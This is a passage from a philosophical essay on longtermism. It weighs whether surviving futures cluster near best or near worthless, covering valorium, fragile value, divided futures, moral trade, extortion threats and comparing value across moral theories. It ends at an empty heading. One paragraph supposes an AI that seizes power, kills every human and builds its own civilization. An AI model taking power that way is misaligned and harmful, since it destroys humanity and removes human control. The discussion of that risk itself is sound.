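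The reply that beings who are free to end their lives would rarely have lives worse than nothing, if correct, makes vast hells less likely. But for survival to be worthwhile in this calculation, the probability of even this smaller hell would have to fall below one in ten million. The reply also explicitly excludes suffering created to threaten altruists, and anyone making such a threat would have reason to make the hell as large as they could.

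## Whether the best uses of resources far exceed all others

Dichotomy could hold even if value has no upper limit and societies never converge. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi consider a third argument for it, which starts from "the extremity of the best", the claim that the most efficient use of resources yields far more value per unit than almost all other likely uses. They call what this use produces "valorium". If hedonism is true, valorium might be a computer that generates as much pleasure as possible from each joule of energy.

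A society that fills the reachable universe with valorium has an enormously valuable future. If the next most likely uses are a thousand times less efficient, a society that fills it with something else gets only a thousandth of that value, even if everyone in it is content. Futures then form two clusters, but the low-value cluster contains most surviving societies as well as extinction.

### A thousandfold test

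To make "far more" precise, MacAskill and Assadi consider all the ways people might use resources if humanity avoids near-term extinction, each with its probability and its efficiency, or value per unit of resources. They compare two groups of uses. The best group contains every use at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient one. The ordinary group contains the other uses with positive value, except any at least 90% as efficient as a use at the 99.9th percentile. They define the extremity of the best as the claim that the ordinary group's average efficiency is less than a thousandth of the best group's.

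Suppose that valorium yields 10,000 units of value per joule and that 1% of all resources are likely to go to it. Most other uses yield 1 unit per joule, but a few yield 1,000. If one in 200 of the remaining joules goes to the 1,000-unit uses, the average outside valorium is about 6 units, and valorium is about 1,700 times as good. If one in 100 goes to them, the average is about 11 units, valorium is only about 900 times as good, and the claim is false. So the answer depends heavily on how often people will do something quite good that isn't the best.

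The comparison also leaves out harmful uses. MacAskill and Assadi expect that some future people may try to maximize the good and that far fewer may try to maximize the bad. If anyone succeeded in maximizing the bad, the future's value could be far below zero, and Dichotomy would be false even if valorium were a thousand times better than every ordinary good.

### Possible uses and likely uses

Nearly every possible arrangement of matter is just gas, dust or rock, and so worthless. MacAskill and Assadi reject the inference that the best use of resources must therefore be far better than almost anything people will do, because a use can be rare among the possible ones and still be likely. For example, almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, but that doesn't make General Motors unlikely to build one.

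The comparison with General Motors is a good reply to that argument, but we can't infer from it how well future people will do. General Motors knows what a car is, and its customers want one. Future people will presumably avoid worthless uses of resources, but they may aim at something a little different from what is best, and we don't know how much value they would lose by doing so.

MacAskill is more confident in *No Easy Eutopia*, where he and Moorhouse argue that the value of likely uses is probably fat-tailed, with a few uses much better than nearly all the rest. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations follow this pattern. In a note to the essay, Forethought also argues for this from the point that the vast majority of possible uses have essentially no value, an inference that MacAskill and Assadi later warned against.

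However, MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay defends a claim that is easier to establish, that few futures are even half as good as the best feasible one. This would be true if ordinary uses of resources were between 1% and 30% as valuable as the best use. But the thousandfold claim would then be false, and raising a surviving future from 1% to 30% of the best would be a huge improvement. Near-best futures can therefore be very rare even if the other futures differ greatly in value.

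A fat tail is therefore not enough. Suppose every use has positive value, and each standard deviation above the median multiplies its efficiency by 3. If physical limits rule out anything more than five standard deviations above the median, the best uses are about 130 times as good as the average ordinary use. If each standard deviation multiplies efficiency by 10 instead, they are more than 8,000 times as good. Both distributions are fat-tailed, but only the second passes the test. MacAskill and Assadi think some limit of this kind very likely exists. For example, if value depends on conscious experience and experience depends on computation, the amount of computation a joule can power limits the value it can produce.

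### How much better the best experiences are

Most of the evidence concerns pleasure and pain, so it is easiest to apply if hedonism is true. Some people describe experiences that seem vastly better than the rest of their lives. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, said that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his seizures. If he meant this literally and the bliss lasted ten seconds, it was more than 30 million times as good as an average moment, since ten years contain about 315 million seconds. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that either man would have made the trade.

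Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to measure such differences. They hypothesized that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they paid people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, $1.75 each to complete a survey. After they removed 13 likely bots or careless answers, 97 adults remained.

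Each person described their most intense pleasures and pains and rated them from 0 to 10. They then estimated how many times more intense the top experience was than the second. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. After the researchers removed ambiguous or inconsistent answers, the middle half of the remaining 77 ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 for pleasure and from 1.5 to 5 for pain.

If a person's top experience is twice as intense as the second, a few more steps of that size would cover a wide range, since seven doublings give a factor of 128. But the largest gap in a fat-tailed distribution is usually at the very top, so the lower steps are probably smaller. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences, and found that a fat-tailed distribution matched the answers better than a normal one. This is weaker support than it sounds, because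 they rescaled all the results to run from 0 to 1 and so compared the shape of the distributions, not the size of the ratios.

Respondents' numerical ratings were also inconsistent with their verbal comparisons. The median pleasure ratings were 9.6 for the best experience and 8.5 for the second best, a ratio of only 1.13. More than 85% of respondents gave a larger ratio in words than their ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that the scale is compressed at the top, so the step from 9 to 10 may represent a tenfold difference or more. Or people may use "twice as good" loosely. Some respondents said their most intense experience was half as intense as their second, and about one in six of the 77 gave the second a higher rating. The researchers acknowledge that memory, exaggeration and trouble with numbers could have affected the results, and they call for a larger study.

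Research on perception suggests that the best uses of resources may not be far better than the rest. According to the Weber-Fechner law, the strength of a sensation rises with the logarithm of the stimulus, so multiplying the stimulus by ten always adds the same amount of sensation. If stimuli of 10, 100 and 1,000 units produce sensations of 1, 2 and 3, a sensation of 1,000 would need a stimulus of 10^1000. Light, sound and weight roughly follow this law, and MacAskill and Assadi cite some indication that pleasant feelings do too. But the law might hold only within each kind of experience. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, though holding even one may be many times better than eating ice cream.

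The meaning of "a hundred times as intense" is also unclear. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy answer with a thought experiment in which someone feels a slowly increasing pain and reports each time they notice a difference. Each report counts as one step, and someone with a greater capacity for pain would report more steps. However, they suggest that people may notice an increase only when it reaches a certain percentage, though smaller increases also add to the pain. If people notice only increases of 10%, a pain that grew a hundredfold would produce just 48 reports. The number of steps would then greatly understate the range of intensity, so the thought experiment doesn't settle which scale is correct.

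### Gambling ten years of life

People's choices are another source of evidence. MacAskill and Assadi say that in informal polls, most people would refuse a 50% risk of death for a 50% chance of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. The refusals may show only that people don't want to die, so MacAskill and Assadi also offer choices in which nobody dies early.

Suppose you can choose a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences of your life. One alternative is a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years whose value to you is zero. Another is three days of the best possible experience, followed by almost ten years at zero. If you care only about total wellbeing, preferring the guarantee to the gamble implies that you think the best possible experience is less than 1,000 times as good as your own best.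 Preferring the guarantee to the three days implies a limit of about 1,200 times. MacAskill and Assadi think the guarantee is better, or at least not clearly worse, though they admit that we may be unable to imagine the alternative.

These choices compare the best possible experience with the best moments of a human life, while the thousandfold test compares valorium with an average ordinary use of resources. Someone could think the best possible experience is 200 times as good as their own best, and that a typical future experience will be a tenth as good as their own best. They would prefer the guarantee in both cases and still think the best possible experience is 2,000 times as good as a typical one.

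There is also reason to expect that happiness could reach much higher peaks than any human has felt. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, not happiness. An animal can lose all its future offspring within minutes by being eaten, but nothing can add a comparable number in so short a time. This may be why terrible pain is so much easier to cause than rapturous joy. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that differently designed minds might have joys at least as intense as our worst pains.

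Even a perfect measurement of an experience's intensity would leave out the energy needed to produce it. A mind that felt ten times as much joy as ours but needed ten times as much energy would be no more efficient, while one that felt only as much joy as a happy person but used a thousandth of the energy would be a thousand times as efficient. The best uses of resources could therefore far exceed all others even if no experience is much better than those we already have.

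On other theories of wellbeing, we have even less evidence. Suppose someone creates a being that wants a certain wonderful life vastly more than it wants the best human life today. If wellbeing is getting what you want, the being may gain far more from the wonderful life than we would, or it may only gain far less than we do from a good human life. And if appreciating beauty is good in itself, it is hard to say whether the most profound possible response to beauty would be worth more than a thousand people's ordinary enjoyment of a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that we should be agnostic about the extremity of the best. That seems right, since the evidence is mostly about human feelings and the claim is about the efficiency of unknown technologies.

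### Fragile value

People might also lose most of the value of the future by getting one important thing wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a future not shaped in detail by human values would contain almost nothing of value. He imagined a mind that shared nearly all our values but lacked our dislike of boredom, and so repeated one highly refined experience forever.

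This example is persuasive if variety is essential to a good future. A hedonist might reply that the repeated experience is valorium. If so, a society that insisted on variety would be making the mistake, so the hedonist still has reason to worry that people will choose the wrong future.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list many ways in which a rich and free society could make such a mistake. It might ban the most valuable experiences, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. It might own digital minds that it should have treated as citizens, or care too little about later generations. If people discounted future benefits by 2% a year, they would prefer one unit of value now to 390 million units in a thousand years.

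Serious moral failures have often gone unnoticed by the people responsible. Many past societies practised slavery, and often even the victims did not find it obviously wrong. People today disagree about which of our own practices are catastrophic, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the present world fails badly by the standards of many moral views. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million deaths a year, while people who care equally about everyone see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. These views can't all be right, but if any of them is, much of humanity is accepting a disaster.

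A near-best future may also seem easier to reach than it is. People often think their lives would be nearly perfect if they got one particular thing, then want something else once they have it. We might make the same mistake about a society free of today's problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that future people might not feel dissatisfied enough to notice the mistake, because they could design themselves and their children to be content with a mediocre world.

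Their model, in which value is the product of several factors, shows how a single flaw could do so much damage. In one example, Forethought gives a future scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02 because of the 0.03. Many moderate flaws can have a similar effect. The table shows the value of a future that gets the same score on each of ten factors.

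| Score on each factor | Value compared with a perfect score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If ten factors each score 80%, multiplying them gives a future worth 11% of the best, while averaging them gives 80%. Which method is right depends on whether one good thing can make up for the lack of another. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a person can have everything except good mental health and still be much worse off than someone who has it all. But severe depression doesn't usually make the rest of a life worthless, and a lack of cultural diversity might reduce a happy society's value by only a third. The multiplicative model makes value very fragile partly because any factor can reduce the total to zero.

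It also treats the factors as independent, although a society that reasons well about one moral question will probably reason well about others. Suppose instead that a society gets the same score on all ten factors, and that this score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The future is then worth less than 10% of the best in 79% of cases, between 10% and 90% in 20% of cases, and more than 90% in only 1%.

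Fragility therefore gives us reason to doubt that survival will lead to a near-best future, but it is a poor argument for Dichotomy. If a future scores 80% on all ten factors, raising one of them to 90% makes the whole future 12.5% better. By Ord's formula, this is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. Such a society could gain a great deal from changes unrelated to preventing extinction.

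### When survival itself is a catastrophe

Suppose the extremity of the best is true and most surviving societies never produce valorium. Those that can no longer change course have permanently lost nearly all of their potential. Bostrom calls this flawed realization, and it is an existential catastrophe on his definition, however pleasant these societies are to live in. Forethought uses "existential catastrophe" more narrowly, for a near-total loss of value this century through something like extinction or permanent disempowerment. Part of the disagreement between Maxipok's defenders and critics is therefore about whether a comfortable future worth a thousandth of the best counts as an existential catastrophe.

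On Bostrom's definition, the total risk would be far higher than the 10–20% estimates he reported. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving society has a 5% chance of producing valorium. The probability of an OK outcome is 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add only 0.05 points to this probability, while raising the chance that survivors produce valorium by one point would add 0.8 points, 16 times as much. Someone following Maxipok would then have more reason to improve society's values and decisions than to prevent extinction, unless preventing extinction were much easier.

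This does answer the best-known objection to Maxipok. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% less valuable, and Maxipok requires us to form it anyway. If only valorium matters, a government would most likely make the future 5% less valuable in expectation by making valorium less likely. Suppose it lowers the chance that survivors produce valorium from 20% to 19%. The probability of an OK outcome is then 19.8% without the government and 19% with it, so Maxipok requires us not to form the government.

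But Maxipok gets this right by giving nearly the same advice as its critics. They want people to improve the values and institutions that could shape the distant future, and someone following Maxipok would now do the same but call it reducing existential risk. This also weakens Bostrom's reply to Beckstead that a broader principle gives less guidance. If 96% of futures are catastrophes, "avoid catastrophe" gives little more guidance than "aim for the best future", and we still have to work out how to do that.

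Following Maxipok and maximizing expected value can still lead to different choices when people can get part of the best future for certain. A society that devoted a twentieth of its resources to valorium would achieve about 5% of the best possible value. Someone who maximizes expected value would prefer this to a gamble with a 4% chance of devoting everything to valorium and a 96% chance of extinction. If an outcome has to be worth at least 10% of the best to count as OK, someone following Maxipok would take the gamble, because the guaranteed future would itself be a catastrophe.

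## Divided futures and uncertainty about value

*Beyond Existential Risk* presents divided futures as the first of two general arguments against Dichotomy. One society might devote a twentieth of its resources to the best use, while others might devote a third or two thirds, and it is hard to see why nearly all of them would choose all or nothing. MacAskill and Assadi think groups with different values may also divide the resources of the future among themselves, perhaps by splitting space into territories roughly in proportion to each group's power when settlement begins. The division could be permanent if star systems are easy to defend.

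Suppose valorium yields 1,000 times as much value per unit as anything else people do. If the groups that produce it hold a share s of all resources, the future is worth

s + (1 − s)/1,000

of the best attainable one. That is about 0.10 if they hold a tenth of the resources, 0.30 if they hold three tenths and 0.70 if they hold seven tenths. Each territory is nearly all-or-nothing, but the future as a whole can have any value in between.

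Division poses the same problem for the argument from convergence. Even if most societies drift towards a near-best form, a third of the territory may be held by a dictator and never do so, and the future would then be worth about two thirds as much as the best one. An individual might also split her budget between her own pleasures, things that are really good and things she wrongly believes to be good.

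People who live before settlement could also influence the shares. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and valorium producers would then hold 30% of all resources. If a campaign raised their share to 31%, its trajectory impact would be 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth only 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. The campaign would not count as reducing existential risk, because the difference between 0.30 and 0.31 is far from drastic.

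An upper limit on value would not solve this problem if some groups caused enough suffering. Suppose the best use of all resources would produce 1,000 units of wellbeing, and value is the tanh of the total, a curve that levels off at 1. A group with 1% of the resources could produce 10 units, which is enough to bring the future almost to the limit. The other groups would then hardly matter, provided they did no harm. But if they caused 9 units of suffering, the net total would be 1 and the future would be worth 0.76. With 9.5 units of suffering it would be worth 0.46, and with more than 10 it would be worse than extinction.

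MacAskill and Assadi conclude that division also undermines Dichotomy on bounded views. On these numbers, though, only a narrow range of harm, from about 8.5 to 9.9 units, gives the future a value between 0.1 and 0.9. Futures with a value below zero, where the harm could grow without limit, are a more serious threat to Dichotomy.

### Whether many groups average out

Dichotomy might hold again if the future is divided among a very large number of groups. Suppose n groups hold equal territories, and each independently has a 50% chance of filling its territory with valorium and otherwise produces nothing of value. If filling every territory is worth 1, the average future is worth 0.5 however many groups there are. But the standard deviation, a measure of how far futures typically differ from that average, is 0.5/√n, so when n is very large, most futures are worth close to 0.5.

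| Number of groups | Standard deviation | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| 100 | 0.05 | Between 0.40 and 0.60 in about 95% of cases |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | Between 0.49 and 0.51 in about 95% of cases |

With two groups, half of all surviving futures fall in the middle, so Dichotomy is false. With 10,000 groups, nearly every surviving future is worth about 0.5. If we include extinction, which has value zero, the distribution again has two sharp peaks. A defender of Maxipok could then say that humanity mainly needs to survive until the division, since the differences between territories will average out afterwards.

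But even if a narrow spread lets us predict the total, we may still be able to change it. If better moral arguments raised each group's chance of producing valorium from 0.50 to 0.51, the whole peak would move from 0.50 to 0.51. Surviving futures would be 2% more valuable, which is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81.6%. This expected gain is the same for any number of groups, because adding a 1% chance of gaining everything, as with one group, is worth as much in expectation as almost certainly gaining about 1% of the best future's value, as with 10,000. Because this action moves a cluster, it violates dichotomy's requirement that no action can move the future outside the clusters.

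The averaging objection is stronger against smaller efforts. Someone who wins over one group out of 10,000 adds only 0.01 percentage points to the value of the future. To add a full point, people would have to influence something that many groups share, such as the moral ideas that are popular when settlement begins.

If groups share influences of this kind, however, their choices are correlated, and averaging across groups reduces uncertainty much less. With a correlation of just 0.1 between any two groups' choices, the standard deviation never falls below 0.16, even with infinitely many groups. Unequal territories have a similar effect. If one group held half of everything and 10,000 others shared the rest, the standard deviation would be about 0.25. The objection is therefore strongest if the groups are small and nothing affects many of them at once. We have little reason to expect those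 conditions if territory follows power.

### Trade between value systems

Defenders of Dichotomy can also reply that groups with different values can trade. The EA Forum's *Moral trade* entry gives the example of Greg, who cares more about animals than about poverty, and Paul, whose priorities are the reverse. Greg thinks it would be better if he gave to anti-poverty charities, and Paul thinks it would be better if he were vegetarian, but neither acts on this. If Paul gives up meat and Greg starts donating in return, both will think the world has improved.

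Trade on a cosmic scale could turn many partly great futures into near-best ones. In an example from Forethought, most people would be satisfied with Common-sense Utopia, while a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other reachable galaxy, giving each group almost everything it wanted. The minority would need little power for this, just as a millionaire who loves coins showing Julius Caesar could buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth.

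This route to a great future requires far less agreement than convergence does. Forethought supposes that a minority, perhaps as few as one in a million people weighted by power, discover what is good and pursue it. They could then bargain with everyone else. For example, if most people cared little about digital minds but would give up little by treating them well, the few who did care could pay the others to do so.

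Groups would have several reasons to trade even after technology stopped advancing. Some might want habitable planets or resources near the Sun, while others wouldn't care where their resources were. Groups might also differ in how long they would wait or how much risk they would accept. Sometimes the same resources can satisfy two views. If one group valued only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they might create people who were both very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls such compromises hybrid goods.

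Trade helps much less if both groups have linear values, so that twice the resources are always twice as good, and neither cares where or when it gets them. If two such groups each hold half of all resources, even a perfect hybrid good could only double what each achieves, as Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out. A hundredfold gain would require a good that is nearly ideal for 100 value systems at once, and in most cases no such good will exist. Having similar views does not help either. Two people who both value worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

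The extremity of the best supports Dichotomy most naturally on a linear view, but trade helps least on that view, where defenders of the argument most need it. If the correct view is linear, the value of the future will depend largely on how many resources that view's supporters have before they trade. Forethought guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists would make up about 1% of people with linear preferences, and those altruists might still disagree about what is good.

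### Goods that everyone values a little

People with linear values might gain far more by trading if they also share a weak common goal. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilizations of happy people. Each values simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as the shared good, and simulations of other people hardly at all.

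If the owners act separately, each makes simulations and gets 1 unit of value. If they all produce the shared good, each gets 0.001 units from each of a million galaxies, or 1,000 units in total. Each owner gains a thousandfold, though none cares much about the shared good. Forethought uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming.

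Each owner, however, would do slightly better by keeping their own galaxy for simulations while everyone else switches, getting about 1,001 units instead of 1,000. Governments usually solve this kind of problem by taxing people. Forethought had hoped that future people could solve it with voluntary contracts, but found this surprisingly difficult. Someone might even alter their own mind to stop valuing the shared good and so avoid contributing to it.

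The gains also depend on how widely power is distributed. In another of Forethought's models, total wealth is $100 trillion, and people value a dollar of private projects five billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good. Neither one person with all the money nor ten billion people acting separately would spend anything on the shared good, but ten billion people who could coordinate would spend $99 trillion on it. This result depends on the form of their preferences. People who always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on each kind of good, which is one way to model what people do now, would not spend more on the shared good when coordination made it cheaper.

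A lone dictator might still fund the shared good if he followed evidential decision theory, an unusual theory of rational choice according to which we should choose the action that would be the best news about the world. If the universe contains vast numbers of distant beings who reason much as he does, his choice to fund the shared good is evidence that they will fund it too, although he has no effect on them. This would also remove the temptation to let others pay, since keeping his own resources would be evidence that the others were keeping theirs. Forethought's authors disagree about how strong this reason would be.

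Widespread coordination could make surviving societies very similar, and so produce a distribution with two peaks. But the higher peak would be near-best only if people shared the right goal. Forethought notes that they might instead share a mistaken idea of pleasure, or even a taste for sadism. They could then cooperate perfectly and still waste or ruin everything they owned.

### Threats and failed bargains

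Bargaining can also make the future worse. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gave her some of his resources. Bob would have less to spend on what is good if he gave in, and the animals would suffer if he refused and Alice carried out her threat. Either way, Bob may well think the world would have been better without Alice. People with the correct moral view may also be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are willing.

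Forethought considers how much value would be lost, on different moral views, if groups spent a small but meaningful fraction of future resources on carrying out threats. If value has an upper limit that applies to goods minus bads, and bads don't weigh much more than goods, the future would probably still achieve most of its possible value. If bads do weigh much more, or if goods and bads have separate limits, the executed threats could cancel most of the value or leave the future worse than extinction. If people could prevent such threats, Forethought thinks trade would be enough to achieve most of the possible value on every kind of view it considers except linear ones.

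Trade could also fail because the wrong people are bargaining. If only a few people have power, there is less chance that any of them holds the correct moral view. Even if power is widespread, a majority could ban an activity that it cares little about but a minority values highly. Timing also matters, because people bargaining now might be satisfied with comforts they soon have enough of, whereas very rich people who already have those comforts may want ever more of something else.

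Forethought still considers trade a more realistic route to a great future than universal agreement. That makes futures of intermediate value less common than the simple division argument implies, but it doesn't establish Dichotomy, because people can affect whether trade succeeds. A lasting institution that prevented extortion might greatly increase the value of futures in which humanity survives without making survival more likely.

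### Averaging over theories

The second general argument against Dichotomy is that we are deeply uncertain about all of these questions. Suppose we give equal credence to two theories about the future. According to the first, every future is worth less than 0.1 or more than 0.9. According to the second, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so 80% of futures fall between 0.1 and 0.9. If we average the two distributions, 40% of the probability lies in that range. Even someone 95% confident in the first theory should assign that range a probability of 4%.

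MacAskill and Assadi point out that this simple argument can fail, because the best futures might be much better if the two-peaked theory is true than if the flat theory is. Suppose the best future is worth 1,000 on the two-peaked theory and 1 on the flat theory. On a common scale, every future on the flat theory then falls within the bottom thousandth. These futures add to the lower peak, so the average distribution still has two sharp peaks.

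This can reverse a decision. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and one project would raise it to 81%. Another project would add 0.1 to the value of surviving futures if the flat theory is true, but nothing if the two-peaked theory is true, since every surviving future would already be near-best. With equal credence and equal stakes, the survival project is worth 0.0075 and the improvement project 0.04. If the two-peaked theory has stakes 1,000 times as large, the survival project is worth about 5 and the improvement project still 0.04. With those stakes, the survival project would be better even if our credence in the two-peaked theory were only 1%.

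So the mixture argument succeeds only if the theories that support Dichotomy don't have much higher stakes than their rivals. MacAskill and Assadi reject one argument that convergence raises the stakes, namely that moral realism might be false without it. Forethought gives a different reason to plan for worlds where people converge, which is that we may be able to achieve more in them.

In Forethought's example, someone has a billionth of all power in a world without convergence, where the future will be a hundred-millionth as good by their standards as if they had all the power. Increasing their power a hundredfold would gain them about a millionth of what they could achieve with all of it. In a world with convergence, they might have an 80% chance of surviving into a future worth 10% of the best. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 would gain as much as the extra power,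 and improving the surviving future by one part in a million would gain roughly the same. Forethought thinks a person who devoted their life to either goal could achieve more than these amounts. This is a reason to give convergent worlds more weight, but a weak defense of Maxipok, since improving the surviving future is one of the two recommended options.

### Comparing stakes across moral theories

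Disagreements about facts can usually be settled on a single scale of value, but competing theories of value may have no common unit. Comparing them requires deciding how much one theory's best future is worth in terms of another's. MacAskill and Assadi consider five methods of doing this, comparing only outcomes that are possible given the laws of physics and the resources within our reach.

- **Range** makes all theories agree on the difference in value between the best and worst possible outcomes.
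- **Best-zero** makes them agree on the difference between the best possible outcome and one worth zero.
- **Worst-zero** makes them agree on the difference between the worst possible outcome and one worth zero.
- **Variance** makes them agree on how widely value varies across outcomes, measured by the statistical variance.
- **Standard value** makes them agree on the difference between two chosen outcomes, such as the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe.

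The choice of method can determine the answer. In *No easy eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles to measure every future as a fraction of the best one. If we then average these fractions across moral theories, we are already using Best-zero. The 40% figure depends on this choice whenever the two theories disagree about what is valuable.

An example with three theories shows how much the methods differ. All three value extinction at 0 and an ordinary surviving future at 1, and they differ only in whether they value a future full of valorium at 10, 1,000 or 100,000. For Variance, we assume that 1% of possible outcomes are valorium futures and that the rest are evenly split between extinction and ordinary futures. The table shows how good the valorium future is on each theory after we put all three on a common scale. The units differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row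 are meaningful.

| Method | Valorium worth 10 | Valorium worth 1,000 | Valorium worth 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range or Best-zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 9.4 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Standard value (extinction compared with an ordinary future) | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Worst-zero gives no answer here, because nothing in the example is worse than extinction.

None of the five methods helps someone who defends Dichotomy with a low upper limit on value. MacAskill and Assadi find that the best futures are never better on such a view than on an unbounded one. The best futures are equally good on both views under Range and Best-zero, and worse on the bounded view under the other methods if the worst outcomes are further from zero than the best. For example, suppose a stubbed toe is equally bad on a bounded and a linear theory. Extra happiness soon adds little value on the bounded theory, but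 it counts in full across billions of galaxies on the linear one. Someone unsure which theory is true would then base their decisions mostly on the linear theory.

Variance and Standard value do support the extremity of the best. But MacAskill and Assadi object that they lead to fanaticism, in which tiny probabilities of enormous value outweigh everything else. Suppose we have 90% credence in a theory on which valorium is worth 10, 9% in one on which it is worth 1,000 and 0.9% in one on which it is worth 100,000. With Standard value, these theories add 9, 90 and 900 to valorium's expected value. If the series continues, each theory is a tenth as likely as the last but adds ten times as much, so the total is infinite, as in the St. Petersburg game. To avoid this, our credence would have to fall by a factor of more than 100 at each step, and MacAskill and Assadi doubt that we know enough to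 be so confident.

The table suggests that this charge is much stronger against Standard value than against Variance. A theory with more extreme values also has a larger variance, so the division in the Variance method removes most of the difference. The problem returns only if the best outcomes also become rarer. If one outcome in a million were a valorium future, the 100,000 theory would give it a value of about 1,000 instead of 10.

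Philosophers have not agreed on a method for comparing value across moral theories. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend Variance as the most plausible way to give every theory "equal say". *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with the same three philosophers, describes the search for a principled method as, in a certain sense, a failure. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) argues that people can reasonably accept several comparisons, so no practical conclusion follows straightforwardly from moral uncertainty.

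Tarsney more modestly proposes comparing only theories that share enough principles to provide a common measure. Two hedonists might agree about how good ordinary pleasures are but disagree about whether the best experience is 10 or 1,000 times as good. Ordinary pleasure gives them a natural unit, so something like Standard value seems right for them. Their disagreement is also partly factual, so evidence about minds and the physical limits of computation could limit the extreme possibilities. A hedonist and someone who values freedom for its own sake have no such unit, and it is much less clear that the theory with the larger numbers should dominate.

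A hedonist who accepts the extremity of the best on these grounds still has to consider who will control the resources, because raising the stakes a thousandfold does not change the share of them that valorium producers hold.

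## Whether changes short of catastrophe last

A group's share of the universe's resources matters for the long run only if the group keeps it. Some defenders of Maxipok doubt that such an advantage could last for millions of years, and they have the same doubt about nearly every other change people might make today. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi use "persistence skepticism" to mean the view that the effects of every event short of extinction eventually fade, including those of world wars, global dictatorships and revolutions in moral values.

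If that is right, Maxipok doesn't depend on Dichotomy, because differences in value between futures in which we survive don't matter if we can't affect which one we get.

### How far ahead we can see

Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two horizons in our view of the future. The planning horizon, usually less than twenty years away, is roughly the limit of our ability to prepare for specific events. The foresight horizon is the point beyond which we mostly can't predict what our actions will lead to. He finds it hard to reason about anything more than a thousand years ahead, and thinks the limit may be much closer if technological change accelerates.

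A few states of the world are so stable that we can predict they will persist past the foresight horizon. Extinction is the clearest case. Cotton-Barratt treats existential catastrophe in general as a basin of attraction, a set of states that a society is unlikely to leave once it has entered. If the effects of everything else fade, the best we can do for the distant future is to make it likely that humanity is still outside that basin at the foresight horizon. Bostrom thinks we can affect what follows technological maturity only by getting there in good condition, which leads to similar advice. But "good condition" could mean more than having escaped catastrophe. Two civilizations might both reach maturity with bright prospects, but one might have a caste system that it never abolishes.

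Cotton-Barratt thinks at least one other basin is worth aiming for, self-sustaining good decision-making that could lead to a great future. He is sceptical about aiming for other lasting states, because most of them would prevent later generations from thinking things through. So even on his view, efforts to do something other than avoid catastrophe can have a predictable effect.

### Maximizing survival alone

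MacAskill and Assadi point out that persistence skepticism would not justify Maxipok even if it were true. If every tyranny eventually falls, no tyranny is an existential catastrophe, and extinction is the only existential catastrophe that remains. The skeptic should therefore maximize the probability that human-originating civilization survives, a narrower rule that MacAskill and Assadi call Max-PS.

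The narrower rule would change what longtermists work on. Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives the highest priority to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An AI that seized power might kill every human, but it would probably then build a civilization of its own. Under Max-PS, that civilization counts as survival because it would have originated with humans, so preventing the takeover would achieve nothing by that rule.

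To object to the AI's civilization, we have to judge that it would be worse than ours and that the difference would last. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill's essay for Forethought, compares this to judging whether the future would be better if the United States or China came to dominate the world. Both are judgments about the quality of a surviving future. A skeptic could reply that human-run futures resemble one another far more than any of them resembles an AI-run one, but would then be conceding that the values of whoever takes power can last. The skeptic would still need to show that the differences between human-run futures are comparatively small, which is close to assuming Dichotomy again.

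Human extinction may also not permanently end civilization in our part of the universe. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilization while the Earth was still habitable. If that failed, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our region. If both chances are 50%, the region would stay empty in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases. Someone with no idea whether these replacements would be better or worse than us might treat them as equally good, and preventing human extinction would then be worth 75% less than it first appeared.

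### What it takes for an effect to last

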